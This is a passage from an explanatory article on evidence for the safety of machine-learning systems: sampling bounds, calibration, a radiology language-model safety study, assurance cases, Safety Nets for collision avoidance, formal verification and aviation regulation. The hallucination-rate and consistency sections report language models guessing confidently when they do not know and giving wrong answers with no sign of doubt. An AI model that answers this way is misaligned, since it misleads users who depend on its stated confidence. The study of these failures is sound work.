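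Their own proposal combines testing with formal verification, which can prove that a network gives the same label to every input in a small region. If the network is known to be right on a region that contains half of the inputs it will receive, their formula reduces the margin for 10,000 test cases from 1.2 points to about 1.0. The work is theoretical so far. To use the method, someone must estimate how often real inputs fall in the verified region, and regions around individual test images may contain very few of them.

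Like the guarantees for abstention, all of these bounds apply only to the population that supplied the cases.

### Using scores to save labels

Confidence scores can reduce the number of labels a hospital needs without putting the result at their mercy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced one way to do this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The hospital uses the scores to estimate the error rate on all its scans, then uses a random labelled sample to correct the estimate:

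$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(e_j - g(x_j)\bigr).$$

Here $g(x)$ is one minus the confidence score, $N$ is the number of unlabelled scans, $n$ is the number of labelled ones, and $e_j$ is 1 if the classifier mislabels scan $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The second term estimates the average error in the scores and corrects for it. If the scores are good, the differences $e_j - g(x_j)$ vary less than $e_j$ does, so the same number of labels gives a more precise estimate.

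Suppose the hospital has 20,000 unlabelled scans. The classifier gives 98% confidence to 80% of them and 60% confidence to the rest, but it is wrong on 4% of the first group and half of the second. The scores give an estimated error rate of 9.6%, but the true rate is 13.2%. With labels for 1,000 more scans, the correction raises the estimate by about 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Using those labels without the scores would give a margin of 2.1 points, and reducing it to 1.8 would take about 1,380 labels.

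The hospital can also use the scores to decide which scans to label. In the same example, it could label 500 scans from each group, measure the error rate in each, and weight the two rates by the groups' shares of all scans:

$$\hat R = 0.8\,\hat R_{\text{confident}} + 0.2\,\hat R_{\text{doubtful}}.$$

The margin is then 1.6 points, which would take about 1,660 randomly chosen labels. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach by choosing cases one at a time and favouring those most likely to reveal errors. It gives less weight to results from cases that were more likely to be selected, so the estimate isn't biased toward difficult cases. Dong and colleagues mention similar work from software engineering, including a method that selects likely errors and still gives unbiased estimates of accuracy.

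If the scores are misleading, the estimate from these methods is still right on average, but it is less precise, sometimes much less. If the hospital checks only 1 in 500 of its confident scans, each error it finds among them counts as 500, so the estimate changes sharply depending on whether the sample includes one. If it never checks confident scans, it has no valid estimate of their error rate.

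The savings also shrink as the target gets stricter. Suppose the hospital wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and 90% of its scans get high confidence. By the rule of three, it would need about 27,000 labeled scans with no model errors from the confident group alone, compared with 30,000 for a plain random sample. It could use far fewer only by assuming that confident answers are rarely wrong, which is what it is trying to test.

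### Driving miles

When failures are rare, estimating their rate by counting them can take an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

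Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death. It would have a 22% chance of passing, and a car exactly as safe as the average driver would have a 5% chance.

Testing for less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. The robotaxi company Waymo has so been able to produce statistical evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's crashes without a person behind the wheel, up to January 2025, with human benchmarks matched for location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo's rates were significantly lower for crashes with any reported injury,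 for crashes with an airbag deployment, and for crashes with a suspected serious injury. For injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

The researchers worked for Waymo, but the crash reports came from a federal database. The result also depends on the human benchmarks, which are uncertain because people don't report every minor crash. Still, it is direct evidence about harm on real roads, and it doesn't depend on whether the cars' confidence scores are well calibrated.

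The same record is too short to show much about deaths. Even with no deaths in 56.7 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human average that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo reported 127 million miles by September 2025, which would lower the bound to 2.4 if there were still no deaths. Larger fleets make the original target much closer than it looked in 2016, since 3,000 cars driving 250 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in about a year. Until the mileage is large enough, the case that such cars cause fewer deaths has to rely on their lower rate of serious injuries. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that whatever prevents most injuries also prevents the rare fatal crashes.

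## Harmful errors made with high confidence

An error rate counts every mistake equally, whether the patient attends an unnecessary appointment or loses an eye. Risk depends on both the likelihood of an error and the harm it would do, and a confidence score estimates only the likelihood.

### When 98% confidence is too low

The expected-cost rule for referring scans becomes very simple when only one kind of error matters. Let $p$ be the chance that the software's label is wrong, $H$ the harm if it is, and $c$ the cost of a referral. The software should act alone only if

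$$p \times H < c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \text{confidence} > 1 - \frac{c}{H}.$$

If missing a disease does 1,000 times as much harm as a referral, software that reads scans should clear a patient only when the chance of disease is below 0.1%. If the software is 98% confident that a patient is healthy, clearing the patient carries the same expected harm as 20 referrals, so the scan should go to a specialist even if the confidence score is perfectly calibrated.

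| Harm of an error, in referrals | Confidence needed to act alone | Error-free cases needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 30 |
| 50 | 98% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 99.999% | 300,000 |

The last column shows the rule of three applied to the cases the software accepts. Checking that any score is high enough becomes harder as the error becomes more harmful.

When some errors do more harm than others, the hospital has to add up the harm of each possible mistake, weighted by its probability. Suppose that missing an early change, which next year's screening would catch, does as much harm as two referrals, while missing a detaching retina does as much harm as 1,000. The classifier gives one scan a 90% chance of being healthy and a 10% chance of showing an early change, so the expected harm of clearing it is 0.2 referrals. It gives another scan a 99% chance of being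 healthy and a 1% chance of showing a detaching retina, so the expected harm of clearing that one is 10 referrals. Since referring a scan does the harm of one referral, the hospital should clear the first scan and refer the second. A rule that cleared scans only when the classifier was at least 95% confident they were healthy would get both decisions wrong.

The full list of probabilities contains what the hospital needs, but only if the 1% is accurate, which the standard ECE doesn't test.

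### Dangerous answers in radiology

Confidence scores would still give good protection if models were usually unsure when they made dangerous mistakes. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 34 language models behaved this way. They built RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 text-based multiple-choice radiology questions. Before any model was tested, a radiologist labelled all 865 answer options and marked a third of them as high-risk, meaning that acting on the answer could plausibly harm the patient, delay treatment or lead to seriously wrong care.

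The 34 models had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters. The team ran them locally from publicly released weights, so the study leaves out the closed models that lead current rankings. Each model answered every question under six conditions, which differed in the information that came with the question. Each figure is a percentage of all questions, averaged over the models.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
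|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's short explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation and one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Text retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report compiled from Radiopaedia by a multi-step search program | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

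The radiologist knew the right answers when writing the explanations, so the second row shows an upper limit that no hospital could expect to reach.

"Dangerous overconfidence" means a wrong and clinically risky answer with a confidence of at least 80%. Confidence here measures agreement among repeated answers and is not a probability of being right. Most models answered each question 20 times, and the team calculated

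$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a s_a \ln s_a}{\ln(K+1)},$$

where $s_a$ is the share of replies that chose option $a$ and $K$ is the number of options (the extra 1 allows for invalid replies). On a four-option question, 19 matching replies out of 20 give a confidence of 88%. If 18 match and the other two agree with each other, it is just under 80%.

When the models had only the question, their average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. These figures were 98.5% and 85.4% with the radiologist's explanation, and 96.8% and 93.0% with the multi-step search report. Good evidence made high-risk errors much rarer, but the models still made the remaining ones consistently.

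Wind and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a usable safety signal, partly because the typical gap in confidence between right answers and high-risk errors was well under the 30 points they think a filter would need. That threshold is rather arbitrary, because a filter can work well despite a small average gap if nearly all right answers score 100% and most dangerous ones score slightly less. The rate of dangerous overconfidence is better evidence. When models were given only the question, about two-thirds of high-risk errors had confidence of at least 80%, so a filter that rejected answers below 80% would have stopped only about a third of them.

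Accuracy was also an unreliable guide to harm. The multi-step search program was more accurate than simple retrieval but had a higher rate of dangerous overconfidence (8.0% versus 5.7%).

### Voting among models

Taking a model's most common answer over repeated attempts, instead of a single answer, did little to help. In an experiment with eight models, this form of voting changed accuracy and the rates of harmful errors by less than one percentage point on average in each of the three conditions tested.

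Wind and colleagues also combined models into four teams of three that decided by majority vote. The teams did better than the average of all 34 models, but on average they did worse than their own best member on accuracy, high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence. One team consisted of large models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. With retrieved text, its vote was wrong on 13% of questions, and all three members chose the same wrong answer on 9%. A doctor who trusted its unanimous answers would have accepted most of that team's mistakes.

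The models often made high-risk errors on the same questions. Without supporting evidence, more than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of 15 questions. These questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for almost half of all high-risk errors. All 34 models got one question about a child's brain scan wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk answer.

These figures depend on who labels the options. A second radiologist, who hadn't seen the original labels, agreed with them on only 59.8% of options when judging which were high-risk. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable because they use the same labels. The test also covers only multiple-choice questions in text, so its error rates don't apply to software that reads scans.

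### How often frontier models guess

The strongest current models have taken a different test, which measures whether they abstain when they don't know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced this set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Their firm, Artificial Analysis (2025), defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{abstentions}}.$$

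This rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. In November 2026, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, so knowing more facts evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing.

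A model's hallucination rate greatly affects how many false answers a user receives. Suppose two models each know 60% of the answers. The first has a hallucination rate of 59%, so it gets about 24% of all questions wrong, and 28% of the answers it gives are false. The second has a rate of 4%, and fewer than 3% of its answers are false. The rate has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that never answered would score a perfect 0%.

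Developers can change this behaviour quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

The test's main index may still reward more guessing than a hospital would want. It gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention, so a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost $k$ points, the break-even chance would be $k/(k+1)$, which is about 99.9% when the harm of a wrong answer is 1,000 times the value of a right one.

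### Right once and right every time

A confidence score based on agreement between a model's repeated answers can catch an error only if those answers vary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently 18 recent models answer simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times.

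The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. For the same five models, the estimates ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
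| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would answer a question correctly in all 16 tries only 70% of the time. It did better because its errors were concentrated on the same few questions. Given this concentration, it would fail at least one of four tries on 2.5% of questions and all four on 2.1%. Repeating a question would therefore reveal few of this model's errors, unless its wrong answers differed from one another. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

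A model's success on one question was also only limited evidence that it would answer near-copies correctly. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one of them and answered the other three correctly on every try. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

Visual mistakes made up 73% of wrong answers. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-try score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A hospital buying software to read images should not expect longer reasoning to fix the software's errors.

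Most wrong answers also gave no warning that they might be wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that an AI judge examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge found lower rates but ranked the three companies in the same order. Kelly and colleagues did not label which correct answers expressed doubt, so the figures don't show whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

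The test overstates how often models fail on ordinary simple questions, because its developers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong. Individual human testers answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try accuracy over all the questions.

### Training a model to report its confidence

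Developers can train language models to give much better confidence scores. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models to state their confidence twice, once before working on a problem and once after answering. Before starting, a model can judge only how hard the problem looks. Afterwards, it can also judge its own solution. The training therefore uses a different target for each score. A model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns the reward

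$$c + f + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{before}} - s)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2\bigr],$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $f$ is 1 if the reply has the required format, and $s$ is the share of attempts at that problem that were right.

Finlay and colleagues trained the models only on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on three unfamiliar tasks: GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which contain factual questions. The table shows the ECE of the 30-billion-parameter model's final confidence score.

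| Test | Trained only to be right | Best rival method | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (familiar) | 16.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| GPQA | 40.0% | 9.0% | 2.5% |
| TriviaQA | 41.8% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| SimpleQA | 94.2% | 37.4% | 39.9% |

The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones much better. After training for correctness alone, the AUROC on each unfamiliar task was about 0.5, no better than chance. With CALIBER, it was 0.73 on GPQA, 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.67 on SimpleQA. One rival method had a marginally higher AUROC on all three tasks, so CALIBER's advantage is mainly in calibration. CALIBER reduced accuracy on the mathematics test by 1.6 percentage points.

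These gains on tasks outside the training data are evidence against the claim that a language model's stated confidence must be uninformative. However, the models were fairly small, and the rival methods were simplified versions. On SimpleQA, the model was right about 5% of the time, but an ECE of 39.9% implies that its average stated confidence was still around 45%.

The reward also does little to make the highest scores accurate. If an answer has a 98% chance of being right and the model outputs 99.9%, its expected reward falls by only $(0.999 - 0.98)^2$, or about 0.0004. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a referral, that small exaggeration would be enough to make the software act alone when it should refer the case. The reward doesn't depend on how harmful an error is.

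Another approach tries to prevent overconfidence from developing. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed that several image classifiers and language models were best calibrated early in training. Further training added little accuracy but made calibration much worse. Their method freezes a copy of the early model and penalises the final model for moving too far from the copy's probabilities. They report better calibration than existing methods across eight models, on image classification and multiple-choice questions.

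### From a missed image to a missed sign

Whether a wrong output hurts anyone depends on the rest of the system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an example from aviation. A neural network checks each image from a camera on a taxiing aircraft for "No Entry" signs. If it finds one, the system warns the pilots.

Pai derives the detector's error limit from the harm an error could cause. The pilots are already watching for signs, so a failed warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. Pai divides this allowance among the system's parts, which limits the detector to one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

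The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and gives a warning if the network detects the sign in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

For $p = 0.1$, this is about 1 in 20,000, well within the limit. The highest acceptable value of $p$ is about 0.124. A network that misses one image in ten could be part of a system that misses very few signs, and a poor score on a single image would matter little.

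But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light, so the errors are not independent. Suppose glare affects 1% of approaches, and the network misses 90% of the images on those approaches and about 9% on the rest. The network still misses one image in ten overall, but the system would fail to warn the pilots on almost every approach with glare. It would therefore miss about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

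Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false and uses it only to set requirements, not to verify that a system meets them. Verification has to use realistic sequences of images, because a test on separate images could show that the network meets its 10% requirement and still leave the danger from glare undetected. By the rule of three, about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would support the limit directly, no matter how errors cluster within an approach. Pai also notes that his requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false alarms.

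The acceptable error rate depends on the system's job. The detector's failures count as minor because the pilots provide the main protection. If the airline relied on the system to stop the aircraft without the pilots, the same missed sign could have much worse consequences, and the acceptable error rate would have to be lower.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

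The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it failed to predict in time that she would cross in front of the car.

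About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own software was in control. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at a phone.

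A car can brake for an object without identifying it, so a wrong label did not have to lead to a death. The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, and a more cautious design could have slowed the car in response. A perfectly calibrated score on each label would not by itself have restored the lost movement history, removed the delay or made the operator look up.

The Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found three contributing failings at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against their growing complacency. It attributed these failings to the company's inadequate safety culture.

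## What assurance adds and where confidence fits in it

A wrong label was only one of the failings behind the Tempe crash. Engineers write an assurance case to look for such failings together before a system goes into use. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A confidence score can be part of the evidence, provided the argument includes a reason to rely on it.

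### An assurance case for the eye hospital

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process for building the machine-learning part of such a case. The process starts from a hazard analysis of the whole system and has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. A developer who finds a problem at one stage may have to return to an earlier one. If the model does badly on images from one camera, for example, the developer may need to collect more training images or reconsider the safety requirement.

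Suppose the hospital wants the classifier to clear a patient without a doctor's review when its score for "healthy" is at least 99%, and to send every other scan to a specialist. A small assurance case might contain the following.

| Part of the case | What the hospital commits to | Where the confidence score comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The software clears fewer than 1 in 200 diseased eyes | The claim covers the classifier and the 99% threshold together |
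| Operational design domain | Adults with diabetes, two named cameras, images that pass a quality check | Not used |
| Hazards | The software clears a diseased eye, a result goes to the wrong patient, or urgent referrals wait in a long queue | Not used |
| Requirement | On each camera, fewer than 1 in 200 diseased eyes score 99% or more for "healthy" | The score decides who sees a specialist |
| Data | Scans from both cameras and every stage of the disease, with confirmed diagnoses | The developer sets the threshold on scans kept apart from the final test |
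| Independent test | About 600 diseased eyes per camera, with no misses | The threshold stays fixed during the test |
| Monitoring | A specialist re-reads a random tenth of the cleared scans | A change in the average score triggers extra checks |
| Response to failure | A named doctor can switch the software off, and the hospital recalls affected patients | Not used |

The requirement depends on what happens after the software gives its answer. Hawkins and colleagues use cancer screening as an example, and ask developers to document how closely an independent clinician checks the output. If a reader checked every scan the software cleared and caught 71% of the disease it had missed, the software could miss 1 diseased eye in 58 and the hospital would still meet its overall limit of 1 in 200. If the reader caught only 39%, the software could miss no more than 1 in 122. The ten British breast-screening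 readers had median rates of 71% without AI prompts and 39% with them, so the hospital shouldn't assume that a human check catches more than the hospital has measured in practice.

Testers must also be able to measure whether a requirement is met. In Hawkins and colleagues' driving example, the instruction to identify pedestrians near a crossing becomes a limit on the size of the boxes the software draws around people. Each box may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian.

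Because the hospital's requirement names each camera, a reviewer can see whether the test evidence matches it. Suppose the hospital had tested only 598 diseased eyes, 500 scanned with one camera and 98 with the other, and found no misses. That would support an upper limit on the miss rate of 1 in 200 for this mix of scans, but only about 1 in 33 for the second camera. The hospital could collect more scans from the second camera or remove that camera from the operational design domain.

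The software uses the confidence score mainly to decide which patients to clear. Before relying on the score for this, the hospital must show that very few diseased eyes score 99% or more, but the scores don't have to be calibrated.

Using the confidence score for monitoring needs separate evidence. If the hospital does 20,000 scans a year, 2,000 of them of diseased eyes, and the software just meets the limit, it will miss ten diseased eyes a year. A random tenth of the cleared scans will contain about one of those misses. If a fault raised the misses to 100 a year, the specialist would find one about every five weeks, and by then about nine other patients with missed disease would have gone home. A falling average score could give a faster warning, but the hospital must first show that the score responds to likely faults. It could photograph volunteers' eyes through a smeared lens or with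 poor focus and see whether the scores fall. For any fault that leaves the scores high, the hospital has only the random sample and the quality check to detect it.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and mainly models trained once on labelled examples. Its top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, and it explicitly assumes that those requirements are correct. The hospital would have to justify this assumption in the safety case for the whole screening service, which would also cover results being sent to the wrong patient.

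### Safety Nets for aircraft

For a few systems, developers can check every case instead of a sample. Christensen and colleagues do this for simplified versions of a new aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its designers calculate the best advisory, such as "climb" or "turn left", for a large grid of situations and store the answers in a table. That table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, and the newest version of one common flight computer has about half a gigabyte. A small neural network can reproduce most of the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. A Safety Net corrects them:

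1. Train the network on every entry in the full table.
2. Run the trained network on every entry and compare its advisory with the correct one.
3. Store each entry that the network gets wrong, with the correct advisory, in a small lookup table.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest entry and check the lookup table first. Use the network only if the entry isn't there.

| | Horizontal advisories | Vertical advisories |
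|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and lookup table | 5 MB | 234 MB |

The combined system gives the correct advisory for every entry in the table.

The lookup table needs no confidence score because the developer already knows which entries the network gets wrong. A rule that distrusted low-confidence advisories would only approximate that list, and it would miss any error made with high confidence. The table corrects errors regardless of the network's confidence. Overfitting isn't a concern either, because Christensen and colleagues train and test on the only entries that exist. They describe the task as compressing a known function. A less accurate network would be just as safe, but its lookup table would take up more memory.

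The guarantee applies only to points on the grid. The horizontal system has 41 values for each of its two angles, spaced 9 degrees apart on average, and a real aircraft's angles will nearly always fall between them. The original system interpolates between entries, whereas this one rounds to the nearest. An earlier Safety Net proved agreement across whole regions, though for a more restricted set of situations. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their proof to whole regions for future work. They also fixed both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second in the horizontal system. They estimate that covering the full range of speeds and distances would take about 1.2 billion entries for each network, compared with 53,792 in their version.

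Checking every entry also can't show that the table's advice is good, because that depends on how well its designers modelled aircraft movements and whether the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly.

The method doesn't carry over to perception because no equivalent table exists for images. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 values per pixel. Even with unlimited computing power, a developer would need the correct label for each of them. A retinal scan may not have a single correct label, since two patients with identical scans can have different diagnoses. The collision-avoidance system doesn't have this problem because it receives positions and speeds as numbers. If a camera and a second neural network supplied those numbers, the second network would need its own evidence.

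### What a proof about a network covers

A toy network shows how formal verification can cover every input in a region without testing them one by one. The network looks at two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and answers "healthy" whenever

$$m = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2) - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) + 0.5$$

is positive. For an image with $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, $m$ is 1.4 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.9. Now let each pixel change by up to 0.1. The first term can't fall below 1.1 and the second can't rise above 1.2, so $m$ is at least 0.4. This short calculation proves that the label stays the same for infinitely many images.

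If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the same method gives a lower limit of −0.1, which proves nothing, even though $m$ never falls below 0.3. The limit is too low because the method lets both terms take their worst values at once, although no single image produces both. To avoid this, verifiers calculate tighter limits or split the region into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen and colleagues note that an early verifier, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small collision-avoidance networks, and that researchers have not used such methods to prove agreement with a complete table of this kind.

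The usual property for image classifiers is local robustness. For a given image $x$, the verifier tries to prove that

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x') = f(x),$$

meaning that no change of up to $\epsilon$ in each pixel alters the label. This doesn't show that the label is right. A network that calls a diseased eye healthy can be provably robust in that mistake. Nor does a small change to each pixel represent a new camera or an unfamiliar disease.

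In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) found that local robustness can depend heavily on chance. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. All ten were almost equally accurate (mean 99.47%, standard deviation 0.06 percentage points). They then used a leading verifier to try to prove each network robust on the same 100 images.

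| Largest change to each pixel | Images proved robust, on average | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The gap between the best and worst networks reached 83 percentage points. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was smaller, at up to 11.8 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on making networks more robust. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval, so some of the gains may be due to lucky random seeds.

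A proof about the network a hospital installs remains valid no matter how much other networks vary. The result undermines the inference from one network to a retrained version, or from the images checked to other images. Le and Cao tested the second inference by splitting their 100 images into two halves. On digits, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of about 0.97. On the Mars pictures, the correlation was as low as 0.31. The study is small, and an image counted as robust only if the verifier finished its proof within five minutes, so some of the variation may reflect how hard the networks were to analyse.

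### Statistical certification from confidence scores

Sampling can be applied to networks that are too large for proofs. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators use a method called RoMA, which takes its measurements from the model's own confidence scores. To test one image, it works as follows:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the image, within a set limit.
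2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would exceed a threshold.

Suppose the tester makes 1,000 altered copies of a scan, and the highest wrong scores average 10% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A threshold of 50% is five standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, about one random alteration in 3.5 million would push the score past it.

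By the rule of three, 1,000 altered copies without a failure support only a failure rate below 1 in 333. Any lower figure depends on the assumption of normality. If 1 alteration in 10,000 changes the label abruptly, a sample of 1,000 will miss it nine times out of ten, and the normality check will then have no sign of it to detect. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that an unsafe system can be certified as a result.

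An extended version, gRoMA, repeats the test on many images from one category, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. It uses only images that the network already labels correctly, so the result measures how stable the network's correct answers are and leaves out its ordinary mistakes.

On collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, the method's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact calculation took hours. For language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality test. One estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true 94.61%, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

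That accuracy is far from what the paper's main example would need. Levy and Perl describe how a regulator could certify an automatic braking system with a failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$ per hour, but they report no measured failure rate for one. Even if one treats the target as a rate per image, getting Hoeffding's margin down to $10^{-9}$ with 99% confidence would take

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3\times10^{18}$$

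images. At a million images a second, that is about 73,000 years. An exact calculation for a test with no failures would need 4.6 billion images, which is still a very large number of independent pictures of pedestrians.

Part of the proposal doesn't depend on RoMA. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions of use before the developer runs the test. The developer then couldn't choose a lenient limit after seeing the results.

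### What regulators and standards ask for

None of the main official documents on safety-critical AI accepts confidence scores as sufficient evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most specific guidance on these scores in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper sets out objectives that EASA expects to use in approving systems, but it is not yet binding.

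In Issue 02, EASA demands generalisation bounds and stable behaviour, and asks applicants to check the bounds on test data. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the training set. Applicants must also test the model's robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog. EASA concedes that theoretical bounds are often too loose for large networks, and suggests calculating bounds from a large separate test set in the meantime. It calls formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations.

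One objective on this list is for the system to indicate its level of confidence in each output, and another is for a monitor to check whether this confidence stays within specified limits. Others are for the system to monitor its inputs and performance and to record the results. The agency wants a confidence level because the outputs may not always be reliable. It treats the score as a safeguard during operation, in addition to the evidence that the model generalises.

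EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June for comment by 12 August. It adds other kinds of AI, such as reinforcement learning, and systems that operate with the human user remote or absent. According to Christensen and colleagues, it splits the generalisation objective into two parts. Applicants would give a bound in advance, then verify generalisation on the finished model. A Safety Net can't meet the first part with current theory, but its exhaustive check meets the second. It is less clear how other developers should meet the objectives. Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that the agency does not specify which tools and processes to use.

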